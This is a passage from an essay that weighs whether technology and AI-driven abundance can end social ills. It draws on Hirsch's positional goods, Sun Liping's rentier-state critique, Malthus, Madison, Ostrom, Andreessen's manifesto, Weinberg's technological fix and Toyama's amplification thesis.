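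The desire for positional goods also varies. Another of Hirsch's sons, the geographer Philip Hirsch, compared advertising in Thailand in the early 1980s with advertising there twenty years later. He thought it had both reflected and encouraged a growing desire for exclusive addresses, prestigious schools and very expensive golf clubs. If advertisers can increase this desire, other influences can presumably reduce it, so it is unlikely to be a fixed part of human nature.

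Positional goods also reveal an ambiguity in the argument Gendron reconstructed. "Scarcity" can mean a shortage of goods that factories and farms can produce more of. Growth might well end that, but plenty of food and housing would not stop people from competing for rank. "Scarcity" can also mean any case in which people want more of something than there is. Ending that might end most conflict, but growth cannot do it, because not everyone can have the top job. The argument seems to work only if the word changes meaning between the third premise and the fourth.

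A utopian could fairly reply that missing out on a sea view is a minor harm. Power is a more serious positional good. A country has one head of government, and nobody can command unless someone else obeys. Nye notes that some people have always measured success by their ability to control others, and suggests that differences in power may one day be the inequality that matters most. He also cites the Soviet Union, where incomes were fairly equal but political connections often determined what a person could buy and where.

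### AI and the promise of abundance

The newest version of the argument relies on AI and robots. "Money won't matter in 2036," Elon Musk told *The Economist* in July 2026, as Oluka (2026) reported in *Elon Musk Says Money Will Become Irrelevant Within a Decade*. He reasons that people want money only to buy goods and services, and that machines will supply more of these than people can consume. According to *An Era of Abundance*, he has also forecast an "age of incredible abundance" in which "everyone can have anything they want" and work becomes a hobby like growing tomatoes.

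Musk proposes a "universal high income" paid by the government. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has also backed a basic income or, alternatively, a "Universal Basic Compute", according to Semafor's *Elon Musk wants to give everyone "universal high income"*. Universal Basic Compute would give people a share of computing power to use or sell. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has made a related case that depends more on what very intelligent machines could discover.

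These are mainly claims that growth will end scarcity, and Musk does not promise that it will also end every social evil. Fox Business' *Musk predicts AI will create 'universal high income'* reports that he put the chance of a future where nobody needs a job at 80%, and said the remaining question would be whether life has meaning when machines do everything better. Almost a century earlier, Keynes called the use of leisure humanity's "permanent problem".

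The journalist Lance Ulanoff, in TechRadar's *Elon Musk's age of abundance is an AI pipe dream*, objects that energy and resources are limited and that AI uses a lot of electricity and water. This is a stronger objection to people having "anything they want" than to there being "enough for everyone", since a limited supply can still be ample for people's needs. His remark about homeless people in New York is more telling, because the city is already one of the richest in the world and its homelessness can't be blamed on a general lack of wealth.

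Another weakness in the claim that money would stop mattering is that money also determines who gets the things factories can't multiply. If a town had ten houses that many people wanted, it would still need some way to allocate them without money. It could hold a lottery, run a waiting list or let an official choose, but when officials chose in the Soviet Union, people began to use connections to get what money would otherwise buy. Semafor jokes that everyone lives in a penthouse in Musk's vision. Robots could build many towers with penthouses, but each new tower would block somebody's view.

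Musk's wealth illustrates the difference between goods and control. After his rocket company SpaceX went public in June 2026, Fortune (2026) put his net worth at more than $1.1 trillion. Asked by the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis whether money was starting to lose its value just as he became so rich, he answered, "Yeah, pretty much." He may be right that abundance would make money matter less for buying goods. But shares also give their owner a say in what companies do, and that would still have some value if goods were cheap.

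### Sun Liping and the oil states

The sociologist Sun Liping thinks that this kind of abundance could create a new social evil. In *要警惕技术乌托邦主义* ("Beware of technological utopianism"), Sun (2026) calls himself a pessimist but does not doubt that the utopians are sincere. He argues that they confuse creating wealth with sharing it, and freedom from work with happiness. He also says that they assume technology is neutral and so overlook who will control it.

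His main argument is a comparison with the oil states of the Persian Gulf. In 1970 the Iranian scholar Hossein Mahdavy proposed the term "rentier state" for a country that gets most of its income from rent, meaning income above the cost of production, by selling a resource to foreigners. Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani developed the theory in 1987. A government funded by oil does not need to tax its citizens, so it does not need their consent. Citizens receive generous benefits and give up their political claims, including representation.

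Sun sees the same structure in a society that lives on AI and pays everyone a basic income. The wealth would again not come from most people's work. The state would hand out money instead of collecting it, and he thinks citizens would have even less bargaining power than people in the Gulf. They might stop demanding jobs or a chance to better themselves, and eventually lose any firm claim to the benefits too. He calls this the ultimate form of the rentier state. Musk's suggestion that the government could issue cheques fits this description closely.

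The best answer starts from Sun's definition, in which the rent comes from foreign customers. Most countries can't expect such income. A government that wanted to fund a basic income from AI profits would have to tax companies at home or own them, and it would need continued public support to do either. Even a country that sold AI services to the whole world would not have to follow the Gulf states. Norway was an established democracy when it found oil, still taxes its citizens heavily and remains a democracy. On this view, the danger depends on the institutions a country has when the money arrives. Sun would partly agree, since he concludes that institutional arrangements matter far more than beautiful promises.

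But this answer leaves two problems. First, if a government depends on taxes from a few AI companies, rentier theory suggests that it will listen to those companies. Second, Norway still needs its workers, who can strike and whose taxes on wages pay for much of the state. If machines did nearly all the work, citizens would lose both kinds of leverage, and no oil state has tested how a democracy would fare under those conditions. Votes, courts and a free press would have to protect people whose labour nobody needed. Voting shares in the companies would probably protect them better than a cheque that a government could stop, though a government could also confiscate shares.

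Sun's prediction depends on rulers having a motive as well as an opportunity. If rulers who already had every material good would still give up some of those goods to make other people obey, their motive would be the wish to dominate, and higher output cannot satisfy that wish for everyone who has it.

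## The case that human nature limits social reform

Critics of utopia think the wish to dominate is only one of several dispositions that no invention will remove. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Serious social ills arise from lasting human dispositions, such as partiality and the love of power.
2. These dispositions stay the same when people's circumstances change.
3. Technology changes people's circumstances and not their dispositions.
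4. Technology alone will therefore not end serious social ills.

The conclusion does not quite follow, because a disposition usually needs an opportunity before it does harm, and technology can remove the opportunity. Horse theft was a grave crime in the nineteenth-century American West and became rare once people stopped depending on horses, though nobody had reformed the thieves. So the critic must also claim that a disposition that loses one outlet will find another. This is true of some ills and false of others. Thieves went on to steal cars, but men who would once have fought duels over insults have mostly not turned to anything as deadly.

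### Godwin, Condorcet and Rousseau

In *Enquiry Concerning Political Justice* (1793), William Godwin, an English philosopher and one of the first anarchists, set out to trace the world's great moral evils to "political institution as their source" rather than to lasting human dispositions. He argued that people are born without principles or instincts, so circumstances form their characters. Their choices depend on their opinions, which political institutions largely control. Better institutions would therefore produce better people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William Godwin* (2003), he expected government to become less necessary as knowledge spread.

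Godwin argued that experience forms people's characters, and some of his evidence came from babies. A baby reaches for a candle flame until it has been burned, and does not blink when something comes near its eyes. But he took this argument too far, since twin studies suggest that genes account for a good part of the differences in temperament between people in the same society.

Godwin is more convincing on greed. He thought people usually want riches out of "the love of distinction and the fear of contempt" rather than for comfort, and that few would prize a palace with nobody there to admire it. Laws then make wealth the surest way to win respect. English game laws, for example, forbade a farm worker to kill the animals that ate his crops, and in France before the Revolution judges bought their posts. But Godwin's explanation still depends on a lasting disposition, since the love of distinction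 would remain after the laws improved. He only expected people to satisfy it in other ways. Bellamy's Dr Leete relies on the same hope.

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, wrote *10th Epoch. Future Progress of Man* while hiding from the revolutionary government in 1793 and 1794, and died in custody soon afterwards. In it he asked whether there was any vice or crime that could not be traced to the "legislation, institutions, and prejudices of the country" where it happened. He blamed ignorance more than Godwin did. He thought people harm the general welfare mostly because they mistake their own interest, and that their violent passions often grow out of habits formed through the same mistake.

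Condorcet made the bold claim that people could keep getting better without any fixed limit, but critics sometimes accuse him of predicting perfect people. Keith Michael Baker explains in a note to his 2004 translation, *Sketch for a Historical Picture of the Progress of the Human Mind*, that "perfectibility" now implies absolute perfection more strongly than it did in eighteenth-century French.

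Jean-Jacques Rousseau also thought society had spoiled people, but he did not expect inventions to help. In his *Discourse on Inequality* (1755) he imagined the first humans as solitary creatures who wanted to survive and disliked seeing others suffer. Once they settled together they began to compare themselves, and their harmless self-concern turned into *amour-propre*, the wish to rank above others. Metalworking and farming made people depend on one another's labour and led to private property, and the rich persuaded the poor to accept a state that protected it. Rousseau admitted that this history was conjecture. If he was roughly right, the love of rank was not part of original human nature, but it is hard to undo, and technology helped to create it.

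### Malthus's island

In *An Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798), Malthus replied to Godwin and Condorcet by supposing that nearly everything Godwin wanted had been achieved. He imagined a Britain without war, luxury or unhealthy cities, where everyone was equal, worked the land and shared food according to need. Benevolence had replaced self-love, and nearly everyone had a family because nobody worried about feeding one.

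Malthus supposed that Britain's population doubles every twenty-five years, as he believed it had in the northern American states. He also assumed that the harvest grows by its starting amount in each twenty-five-year period, which he considered far too generous. If Britain starts with seven million people and enough food for them, then after *n* periods it has 7 × 2ⁿ million people and food for 7 × (*n* + 1) million.

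| Years | People (millions) | People the harvest can feed (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 7 |
| 25 | 14 | 14 |
| 50 | 28 | 21 |
| 75 | 56 | 28 |
| 100 | 112 | 35 |

By the fiftieth year of Malthus's imagined island society, seven million people have nothing to eat. Some pick the corn before it is ripe or hide more than their share. The community calls a convention, which divides the land and protects each holding with penalties up to death. It also establishes marriage, so that each man has to support his own children. The island becomes a society of owners and labourers driven by self-love, much like the real Britain. Malthus stressed that this would happen through the laws of nature and "not from any original depravity of man".

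Malthus gives limited support to people who blame human nature. He assumes only one fixed disposition, sexual desire, and attributes all the vice on the island to hunger. If food supply grew faster than the population, nothing in his account would bring the vices back. In a later edition of *An Essay on the Principle of Population* he moved somewhat closer to the view that human nature is to blame, attributing evil to "the laws of nature and the passions of mankind", though he also conceded that institutions often cause mischief.

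Food production did grow faster than the population, because farmers raised their output far faster than Malthus thought possible and couples had fewer children as they grew richer. Britain now has nearly ten times the seven million people Malthus assumed, and they eat much better than their ancestors did, though partly on imported food. Condorcet had foreseen some of this. He thought people would come to see that they had a duty to give children happiness, not mere existence, and would limit births. Malthus took him to mean promiscuity or "something else as unnatural" and dismissed the idea as a threat to virtue.

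Malthus was also wrong about Condorcet's plan to use the mathematics of probability to run common funds for the old, widows and orphans. He called such schemes "absolutely nugatory", arguing that people who no longer feared poverty would stop working hard. Almost every rich country has since adopted some version of them, and most adults there still work. There is much less evidence for Godwin's larger claim that selfishness and envy would vanish amid plenty.

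### Checks on ambition

James Madison assumed that people's faults were permanent and asked what a constitution could do about them. In *Federalist 51*, a February 1788 essay defending the proposed American constitution, he worried that one branch of government would gradually absorb the powers of the others. He proposed giving the officials of each branch both the legal means and a personal motive to resist. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," he wrote. A president who enjoys power will veto a bill that would strip him of it, even if he has no public spirit.

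Madison admitted that the need for checks and balances reflected poorly on human nature, but added that the need for government itself reflected on it most of all, since "if men were angels, no government would be necessary". He thought institutions could prevent tyranny even though people would always love power. These checks work unevenly, however. The legal scholars Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes argued in 2006 that when one party holds both Congress and the presidency, members of Congress often do better by helping the president than by checking him. Madison also relied on virtue, writing in *Federalist 55* that self-government requires more of it than other systems do.

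The American theologian Reinhold Niebuhr similarly held that people's capacity for justice makes democracy possible and their inclination to injustice makes it necessary. Law & Liberty's *Reinhold Niebuhr, Christian Democratic Realist* quotes his view that even the saintliest achievements contain "some corruption of inordinate self-love". He also thought that people who at first want only to live in security come to want power over whatever might threaten them.

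Niebuhr became a pastor in Detroit in 1915, hoping that personal love would bring social justice. According to EBSCO's *The Nature and Destiny of Man*, he found the main problem there was social structure, not personal ethics. In *Moral Man and Immoral Society* (1932), he argued that groups behave worse than the individuals in them because a group is less able to restrain its impulses or understand what outsiders need. Loyalty makes this worse, because a country can use a soldier's entirely unselfish devotion for its own selfish ends.

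Psychologists have tested a modest version of this idea with games in which both sides do well if they cooperate, but each is tempted to cheat. In a 2003 review of 130 comparisons, Tim Wildschut and colleagues found that groups generally played more competitively against each other than individuals did. Games for small sums are very different from foreign policy, but the results suggest that a society of decent people can still treat its neighbours badly.

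Niebuhr also thought every increase in human power could do harm as well as good. Christianity Today's *Reinhold Niebuhr's Concept of Power* (1962) illustrates this with atomic energy, which promised progress and security but also brought the threat of destruction. The claim is plausible if it means that both uses will appear, but much less so if it means that they will balance. Vaccination ended smallpox, which had killed hundreds of millions of people in the twentieth century alone. The Soviet Union later prepared the virus as a weapon, but nobody has used it, and the gain so far is enormous.

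### Seven centuries of murder

The murder rate has changed a great deal over the centuries, which would be unlikely if lasting dispositions set the level of social ills. The criminologist Manuel Eisner collected estimates from European court and coroners' records. In England they suggest about 23 homicides a year per 100,000 people in the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries, about 7 in the sixteenth and around 1 in the twentieth. In the Low Countries the rate started at about 47. Medieval populations are uncertain, and modern surgeons save many people who would once have died of a stab wound. But most of the English fall came before 1800, when surgeons could do little.

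In 1939 the sociologist Norbert Elias offered an explanation for the long decline of violence in Europe. Kings took the right to use force away from nobles, and life at court rewarded people who could control themselves. Elias thought this self-control became a habit that people kept even when nobody was watching. Steven Pinker, who popularized Manuel Eisner's homicide figures in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), added trade and reading to the causes.

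A critic can reply that people's conduct changed but their dispositions did not, and that they are as violent as ever but fear the police. Pinker's own account of Montreal's one-day police strike in October 1969 fits this reply. Robbers held up half a dozen banks, crowds looted shops, and Pinker, then a teenager, stopped believing in anarchism. But one day is too short to show whether habits of self-control would last, and most people in the city did not loot.

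There is also some evidence that readiness to fight varies with upbringing. In an experiment that Dov Cohen, Richard Nisbett and colleagues published in 1996, a stranger bumped into male students in a corridor and swore at them. Stress hormones tended to rise sharply in students from the American South, while those from the North were mostly unaffected. The researchers linked this to a culture of honour that grew up where the law was weak and men had to protect their own herds. The samples were small, but fear of the police cannot explain the difference in hormones.

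The critic's reply also depends on what "disposition" means. If it means the bare capacity for rage, it has probably lasted since the Middle Ages, but a capacity compatible with either 23 murders or one explains very little about how much murder there will be. If it means a readiness to draw a knife over an insult, it explains a lot but has plainly changed. The argument must use the same meaning throughout, and its premises are not all true under either one.

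The critics have better evidence in war, which homicide figures leave out. The same states that disarmed their citizens fought two world wars. In a 1943 passage quoted by the theologian Brad East, Niebuhr denied that growth means progress and cited the hatred and "lethal effectiveness" of civilised conflicts compared with tribal ones. Pinker answers that wars have killed a smaller share of humanity since 1945 than in most earlier periods. Others, including the statistician Nassim Taleb, object that huge wars are so rare that several quiet decades prove little. It is too early to tell whether war has declined.

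### Sharing a meadow

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom provided different evidence, about people who avoid ruin without becoming less selfish. To illustrate the danger she studied, suppose ten families share a meadow and keep ten cows each. The more cows there are, the thinner they get, so with *N* cows on the meadow, each cow is worth 200 − *N*. At 100 cows, each cow is worth 100, and each family's herd is worth 1,000.

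One family now adds an eleventh cow, which lowers the value of every cow on the meadow from 100 to 99. The family's herd is worth 11 × 99 = 1,089, a gain of 89, while the other nine families lose 10 each, or 90 in all. Every family has the same reason to add a cow. If they all go on until nobody gains by adding another, each family has about eighteen cows, and its herd is worth about a third of the original 1,000.

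The ecologist Garrett Hardin made the example of a shared pasture famous in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968). He used it to argue that some problems, including overpopulation, have no technical solution, meaning one that requires no change in human values. To protect shared resources, he mainly proposed private property or state coercion.

Ostrom studied real villages, including Törbel in the Swiss Alps, where a 1517 rule forbade anyone to send more cows to the high pasture than he could feed through the winter. A local official could fine people who broke the rule and kept half of each fine, so he enforced it out of self-interest.

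In the meadow example, a small penalty can be enough. If *q* is the chance of being caught, a family will leave its eleventh cow at home when the fine is above 89/*q*. Neighbours who share a pasture notice almost everything, so *q* is close to 1 and a fine of 90 works. An inspector from a distant capital who catches one offender in ten would have to charge more than 890, and the families might resist a fine that large.

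Ostrom's herders could be just as partial to themselves as Hardin's, so her cases support the idea that dispositions last but count against the idea that the ills must last too. She also reported failures, including Turkish fisheries where too many competing boats arrived for the fishermen to agree on limits. Most of her successes were small groups whose members expected to deal with each other for decades. A rule, rather than a technology, saved the pasture at Törbel, so all her findings are consistent with the narrower claim that *technology alone* will not end serious ills.

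### Whether inventions change what people want

Condorcet expected better tools and laws to bring prosperity, and prosperity to dispose people "to humanity, to benevolence, and to justice". The political scientist Ronald Inglehart found a somewhat similar pattern in surveys from the 1970s onwards. People who had grown up in secure, prosperous times gave more weight to free expression, and less to order and economic security, than people who had grown up poor. But people may be more tolerant when answering a survey than in a crisis.

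Malthus offered a theory of why people had long disgraced unmarried mothers more than the fathers. A woman whose partner left her could not support a child, so everyone else had to, and shame was an easy way to prevent this. He added that people still felt the disgrace after they had forgotten the reason for it. If he was right, contraception should slowly weaken the shame by removing the reason.

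The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde, Jeremy Greenwood and Nezih Guner have argued that as contraceptives improved, parents and churches had less to gain from teaching girls to be ashamed of premarital sex. By their figures, about 6% of American women in 1900 had sex before marriage by the age of nineteen, and about 75% did a century later. Better wages for women and weaker churches may also have played a part, and the effects are hard to separate. Sexual desire may have stayed the same, as Malthus assumed, but people's judgement of others changed, and much cruelty depends on such judgements.

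The evidence that literacy changes how people think is weaker than its reputation suggests. In the early 1930s the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria gave reasoning problems to peasants in Central Asia. In one, he told them that all bears in the far north are white and that Novaya Zemlya, a group of Arctic islands, is in the far north, then asked what colour the bears there were. People who could not read often refused to answer because they had never been there, while those with a little schooling usually solved the problem. Luria concluded that literacy and collective farming had changed the way people thought.

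But his readers had also been to school, so he could not tell whether reading or schooling mattered. Sylvia Scribner and Michael Cole separated the two by studying the Vai people of Liberia, many of whom learn a local script at home. In 1981, they reported that schooling went with better performance on this kind of problem, while the script alone mainly improved skills close to reading and writing. So the technology of writing changed people less than the schools that usually teach it.

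Even if inventions can change people, utopians need them to change people for the better. Cigarette-rolling machines, which came into use in the 1880s, made smoking so cheap that millions of people developed a craving they had never had. A drug that reliably made people kinder would support the utopians' case better, but it may not be possible to make one.

### Sowell's two visions

The economist Thomas Sowell argued in *A Conflict of Visions* (1987) that many political disputes stem from different assumptions about human nature. In the constrained vision, people are permanently limited in knowledge and goodness, so a society has to arrange incentives to get tolerable results. In the unconstrained vision, people can learn to act directly for the common good, and the main obstacle is bad institutions or the failure to use reason. Sowell's clearest example of the unconstrained vision is William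 Godwin.

He illustrates the first with Adam Smith, who supposed that a humane European would be sorry to hear that an earthquake had swallowed China but would still sleep soundly, whereas he would lie awake if he expected to lose his little finger the next day. Smith asked what keeps people with such feelings from sacrificing strangers to save a finger, rather than how to teach them to care equally about China. He thought the restraint came largely from conscience and the wish to deserve respect.

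People with the constrained vision expect policy to involve trade-offs, in which less of one evil usually means more of another, while those with the unconstrained vision hope for solutions. Sowell, who sympathizes with the constrained side, granted that some thinkers fit neither vision. Marx, for example, thought people had been prisoners of their circumstances throughout history but would be free of them under communism.

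Bellamy is also hard to place. Leete denies that human nature has changed, which sounds constrained, but his Boston has solved poverty, crime and politics with almost no trade-offs. Sowell's scheme combines a belief about human nature with a belief about what reform can achieve, and Bellamy shows that a writer can accept one without the other.

### The Techno-Optimist Manifesto

Marc Andreessen, an American investor who co-founded the browser company Netscape, made this combination explicit. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) wrote that he and people who agreed with him were "not Utopians" and named Sowell's constrained vision as their own. He also listed Thomas More's *Utopia* among his enemies. Meyer (2023), in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, rejected the claim that he was not a utopian.

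The claim is partly fair. Andreessen praises markets because they "do not require people to be perfect, or even well intentioned". He also thinks they give a peaceful occupation to people who would otherwise raise armies. That is an old and constrained idea, which the economist Albert Hirschman traced to writers before Smith who hoped the desire for money would tame more violent passions. Andreessen also thinks human wants are infinite. If so, growth can never end scarcity in the wider sense of people wanting more than there is, and the argument Gendron reconstructed fails.

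Andreessen thinks more technology can solve any material problem, and he calls AI a "universal problem solver". He wants to drive intelligence and energy "to infinity". He sees no inherent conflict between his "techno-capital machine" and the natural environment, or between profits and a welfare system. Sowell's constrained thinkers look for trade-offs, but Andreessen, who heads the relevant passage "Not Utopia, But Close Enough", mostly denies that there are any.

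The word "material" could reconcile the two halves and make the manifesto compatible with the fallibility argument. He lists hunger, darkness, cold and pandemics among the problems solved, and he doesn't claim that any invention has cured cruelty or the love of power. But he also believes that "everything good is downstream of growth", which excludes goods that depend mainly on how people treat each other.

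If inventors and investors are as flawed as everyone else, a follower of Madison would want someone with the power and the motive to check them. Andreessen names "risk management", "tech ethics" and "trust and safety" as parts of a campaign against technology. He relies instead on competition, asserting that markets prevent monopolies and cartels. Adam Smith, whom he lists among his patron saints, warned that people in the same trade seldom meet without conspiring to raise prices. Competition also does little for people who are neither buyers nor sellers, such as those who live downwind of a factory. Andreessen reasonably worries that regulators are fallible too and can block things that would have saved lives, but that is a case for checking regulators as well as inventors.

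### When it is fair to call a reform futile

Hirschman gave reformers an answer to pessimists in *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991). He found that opponents of reform had used the same three arguments for two centuries. They predicted that a reform would backfire, endanger something already won, or change nothing because the real causes lay too deep. He called the last argument the futility thesis. Malthus gave a clear example when he described human institutions as "mere feathers that float on the surface" compared with the deeper causes of vice.

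One of Hirschman's main examples is the right to vote. Around 1900 the Italian theorists Gaetano Mosca and Vilfredo Pareto argued that a small elite always rules, so extending the vote to everyone would make no real difference. Elites still have far more influence than ordinary voters, but the poor gained pensions, schools and hospitals partly because politicians needed their votes. Hirschman thought critics who call a reform futile usually do so before anyone has had time to learn from it and repair it, and that their scorn discourages people from trying.

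The fallibility argument is plainly one of the stock arguments against reform that Hirschman described, but that does not make it false. Patent examiners reject every perpetual-motion machine on the same grounds, and they are right each time. Hirschman pointed out that progressives have stock arguments too, such as the claim that disaster will follow unless society acts at once. Andreessen uses one of these when he calls deaths that a delayed AI could have prevented "a form of murder".

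The charge is fair when the critic's reasoning would have ruled out reforms that later succeeded. Someone who argues that laws cannot reduce killing because people are violent by nature could have made the same argument in 1300 and would have been wrong. The charge is unfair when the critic explains what blocks a particular reform and what evidence would count against the explanation. Hirsch did this with positional goods, since no increase in output can put a hundred families in ten houses. Malthus did it sometimes. He was guessing about human laziness when he called Condorcet's pension funds useless, but his argument about the island rested on two growth rates that anybody could measure, so later generations could find out that he was wrong.

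## Whether technology gets round human failings or magnifies them

Alvin Weinberg, who ran Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, agreed with the critics of utopia that people are very hard to improve, and he thought this was a good reason to turn to engineers. Johnston (2018), in *Alvin Weinberg and the Promotion of the Technological Fix*, credits him with coining the term "technological fix" in 1965. The computer scientist Kentaro Toyama, who helped found Microsoft's research laboratory in India, instead thinks technology mostly magnifies what people already want and can do, so it tends to help least where people most need help.

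### Weinberg's four examples

Weinberg (1966), in *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?*, reasoned that a social problem exists because many people behave in ways that harm society, so a reformer has to persuade all of them. Engineers need far fewer people to agree. The Manhattan Project, for example, was comparatively simple to set up once President Roosevelt had decided to pursue atomic energy. Weinberg therefore preferred devices to persuasion, even where a device would only make the problem easier to solve.

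He thought the most important new one was the intrauterine device, or IUD, a contraceptive that a doctor inserts. A woman only has to decide once to use an IUD, but she has to stay motivated every day to keep taking the pill. If she has a 98% chance of keeping up with the pill in any month, the chance that she will still be taking it after five years is 0.98 to the 60th power, or about 30%.

India's government began a mass IUD programme in 1965, and Weinberg cited the early results as encouraging. Insertions peaked at around 900,000 in 1966–67 and roughly halved within two years. Many women had pain and heavy bleeding, and clinics working to official targets often gave them no aftercare. The government then turned to sterilisation, and in 1976–77 more than six million Indian men had vasectomies, many under pressure from officials. The IUD itself succeeded, and well over a hundred million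 women worldwide now use improved versions. It spared women the daily effort of contraception, but it didn't make officials more careful or less willing to coerce people.

Weinberg's boldest example was the hydrogen bomb. He argued that Christians had urged people to be good for centuries without ending war, but that weapons designers had left leaders with "no rational alternative to peace". The bomb relied on the instinct for self-preservation, which even bad leaders usually have.

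No two nuclear powers have ever fought an all-out war, though India and Pakistan have fought on a smaller scale. This is weaker evidence for deterrence than it looks, because if the chance of nuclear war had been 1% every year since the first hydrogen bomb test in 1952, the world would still have had a 48% chance of reaching 2026 without one. Deterrence also depends on nobody making a terrible mistake. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that American missiles were on their way, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. Nuclear weapons have probably made leaders less willing to start a major war, but they have also made errors of judgement far more dangerous.

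Weinberg himself called his third example fanciful. The government could give air conditioners and free electricity to every Black family in Watts, the district of Los Angeles where 34 people had died in riots in August 1965, on the theory that riots go with hot, humid weather. The psychologists Merrill Carlsmith and Craig Anderson later found some support for the theory, since American riots between 1967 and 1971 were more likely on hotter days. But the Watts riots began with a police arrest, and Los Angeles rioted again in the mild spring of 1992, after a jury failed to convict the police officers filmed beating Rodney King. By then air conditioning was common in American homes. Economists do give it most of the credit for a steep fall in deaths from heat.

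Weinberg was most confident about desalination. Campaigners wanted people to waste less water, or to stop moving to dry places like California, but he preferred to supply more. He had little doubt that huge nuclear plants would be desalinating seawater on many coasts within ten to twenty years. He thought the price would eventually fall below ten cents per thousand gallons, cheap enough for farming.

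Hardly any nuclear desalination plants followed. A Soviet reactor on the Caspian Sea desalinated water from 1973 to 1999, while an American project off the California coast was abandoned in 1968 because of its cost. Engineers succeeded instead by forcing seawater through membranes, and Israel now gets most of its drinking water this way. The cheapest large plants sell water for about $1.50 per thousand gallons. Weinberg predicted ten cents, or about a dollar in today's money, so he was roughly right about the price but wrong about the date and the technology.

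He also hoped that a desalination plant would calm the dispute over the River Jordan, because Israel's neighbours would gain little by cutting off its supply. Israel and its neighbours were at war six months after his article appeared, before anyone had built the plant. Israel had water to spare in 2021 and agreed to sell more of it to Jordan, but plentiful water has not brought peace to the region.

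Weinberg conceded much of this in advance. He wrote that technological fixes tend to be incomplete and to replace one social problem with another, and that "technology will never replace social engineering". He thought they could make hard problems easier and buy time for reform. Johnston (2018) remarks in *The Technological Fix as Social Cure-All* that Weinberg seemed to imply technology would soon solve all our social problems, but Weinberg's essay claims much less than the technological utopians did.

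Partial fixes can still be worth having. *Beyond the Technological Fix* lists better street lighting as a partial answer to crime, and a later experiment supports this. In 2016 New York City put bright temporary lights in randomly chosen public housing developments, and Aaron Chalfin and colleagues estimated that serious outdoor crime at night fell there by about 36%. The lights presumably did this without making anyone in the area more honest.

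### Vaccines and reading lessons

In 2008 Daniel Sarewitz, who studies science policy, and the economist Richard Nelson tried to say in *Nature* when a fix will work. They thought people often oversold technology as a cure for social ills, according to ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes*. They proposed three rules:

1. The technology must itself contain most of what connects the problem to its solution.
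2. People must be able to judge its effects by fairly clear and uncontroversial criteria.
3. Research is most likely to help when it improves a standard technical core that already exists.

The main comparison in *Three rules for technological fixes* is between vaccinating children and teaching them to read. Researchers have studied both at length but have made much more progress with vaccines. A vaccine produces immunity even if the nurse is bored and the clinic is shabby. Doctors can tell whether it works by counting cases of disease, and each new vaccine builds on techniques that already work. A reading lesson depends on the teacher, the child and what happens at home, and teachers have argued for decades about which method is best and what counts as reading well.

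Poor reading results can improve, however. Mississippi's ten-year-olds ranked 49th among the American states in reading in 2013 and ninth in 2024. Under a new law, the state had trained teachers in phonics, sent coaches into weak schools and made children who could not read repeat a year. Holding children back may inflate the scores somewhat, since they are older when they take the test. Even so, the improvement came mostly from what Weinberg called social engineering, which he described as frustrating and slow.

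Vaccines still need people's consent. In *The Covid Vaccine and Learning to Love the Technological Fix*, Pielke uses the rules to defend the Covid vaccine and compares such fixes with eyeglasses. Hardly anyone objects to eyeglasses, but many people objected to the Covid vaccine. Measles vaccination has also fallen in parts of the United States, and in 2025 the country recorded more than 2,000 cases, the most in about three decades. The measles vaccine works as well as it ever did, so the rise is due to fewer parents accepting it.

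A fix that meets the three rules may still be unaffordable. Sarewitz and Nelson suggested that machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air were more promising than persuading every country to cut its emissions. These machines work, but they still cost hundreds of dollars per tonne removed and capture a tiny fraction of what people emit.

Evgeny Morozov objects to some fixes even when they work. In *To Save Everything, Click Here* (2013) he uses "solutionism" to mean treating complicated social situations as neat problems with computable answers, often before anyone has asked what the problem is. One of his examples is BinCam, an experimental dustbin with a smartphone in its lid. The phone photographed the rubbish, online workers checked the photos for recyclables, and the photos went on Facebook so that households could compete. Morozov worries that people who recycle to win a game will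 stop thinking about why it matters.

He also argues that people sometimes need to be able to break a rule. Rosa Parks could refuse to give up her seat on a segregated bus in 1955 because the bus could not enforce the rule automatically. If it could have, it would have prevented both the offence and the protest.

This objection applies well to the proposal to supply Watts with air conditioners, which treated the riots as a reaction to the heat when many residents were complaining about the police, jobs and schools. It has much less force against the smallpox vaccine, because nobody had a reason to want smallpox. The objection matters most when people disagree about what the problem is, and Sarewitz and Nelson's demand for uncontroversial criteria would exclude most of those cases.

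### What Toyama's thesis predicts

Toyama started out trying to make devices that would help poor villages. By the time he wrote *Can Technology End Poverty?* (2010), he doubted even the enthusiasm for mobile phones. His amplification thesis, stated most exactly in *Technology as Amplifier in International Development* (2011), is that information technology multiplies what people and institutions already intend and are able to do, instead of adding a fixed benefit of its own.

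It matters whether technology adds to what people do or multiplies it. Suppose a well-run school does 10 units of good a year, a struggling school does 2, and an office of corrupt officials does 4 units of harm.

| | Before | If technology adds 5 | If technology multiplies by 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-run school | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| Struggling school | 2 | 7 | 3 |
| Corrupt office | −4 | 1 | −6 |

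If technology adds the same amount to every institution, the struggling school catches up a little in relative terms and even the corrupt office becomes useful. If it multiplies what each institution already does, the gap between the schools widens from 8 to 12 and the corrupt office does more harm.

Toyama goes further, arguing that technology helps the rich get "proportionately richer". This requires a larger multiplier for people who already have more, because multiplying everyone's results by 1.5 would still leave the good school doing five times as much as the weak one. Toyama gives three reasons why the multiplier is usually larger for them. Richer people can buy better technology, and companies design for them. Educated and well-connected people can do more with the same device. People also differ in what they want to do with it, partly because those who have rarely seen effort rewarded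 have little reason to expect it to be.

He illustrates the point about ability with a thought experiment. A university researcher and a poor farmer from a remote village each get a computer with internet access and a day to raise money for charity. The researcher would raise more, though the computers are identical.

Toyama's main evidence comes from telecentres, a kind of internet café that governments and charities set up in poor villages. Enthusiasts wanted one in each of India's 640,000 villages. Some had striking successes, such as helping a farmer save his okra crop by connecting him to a university expert over video. But many closed because they could not cover their running costs, and the main users were often young men playing games and watching films. He says the best predictor of success was a capable, motivated person who cared about the place. He admits that research on telecentres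 is not very rigorous.

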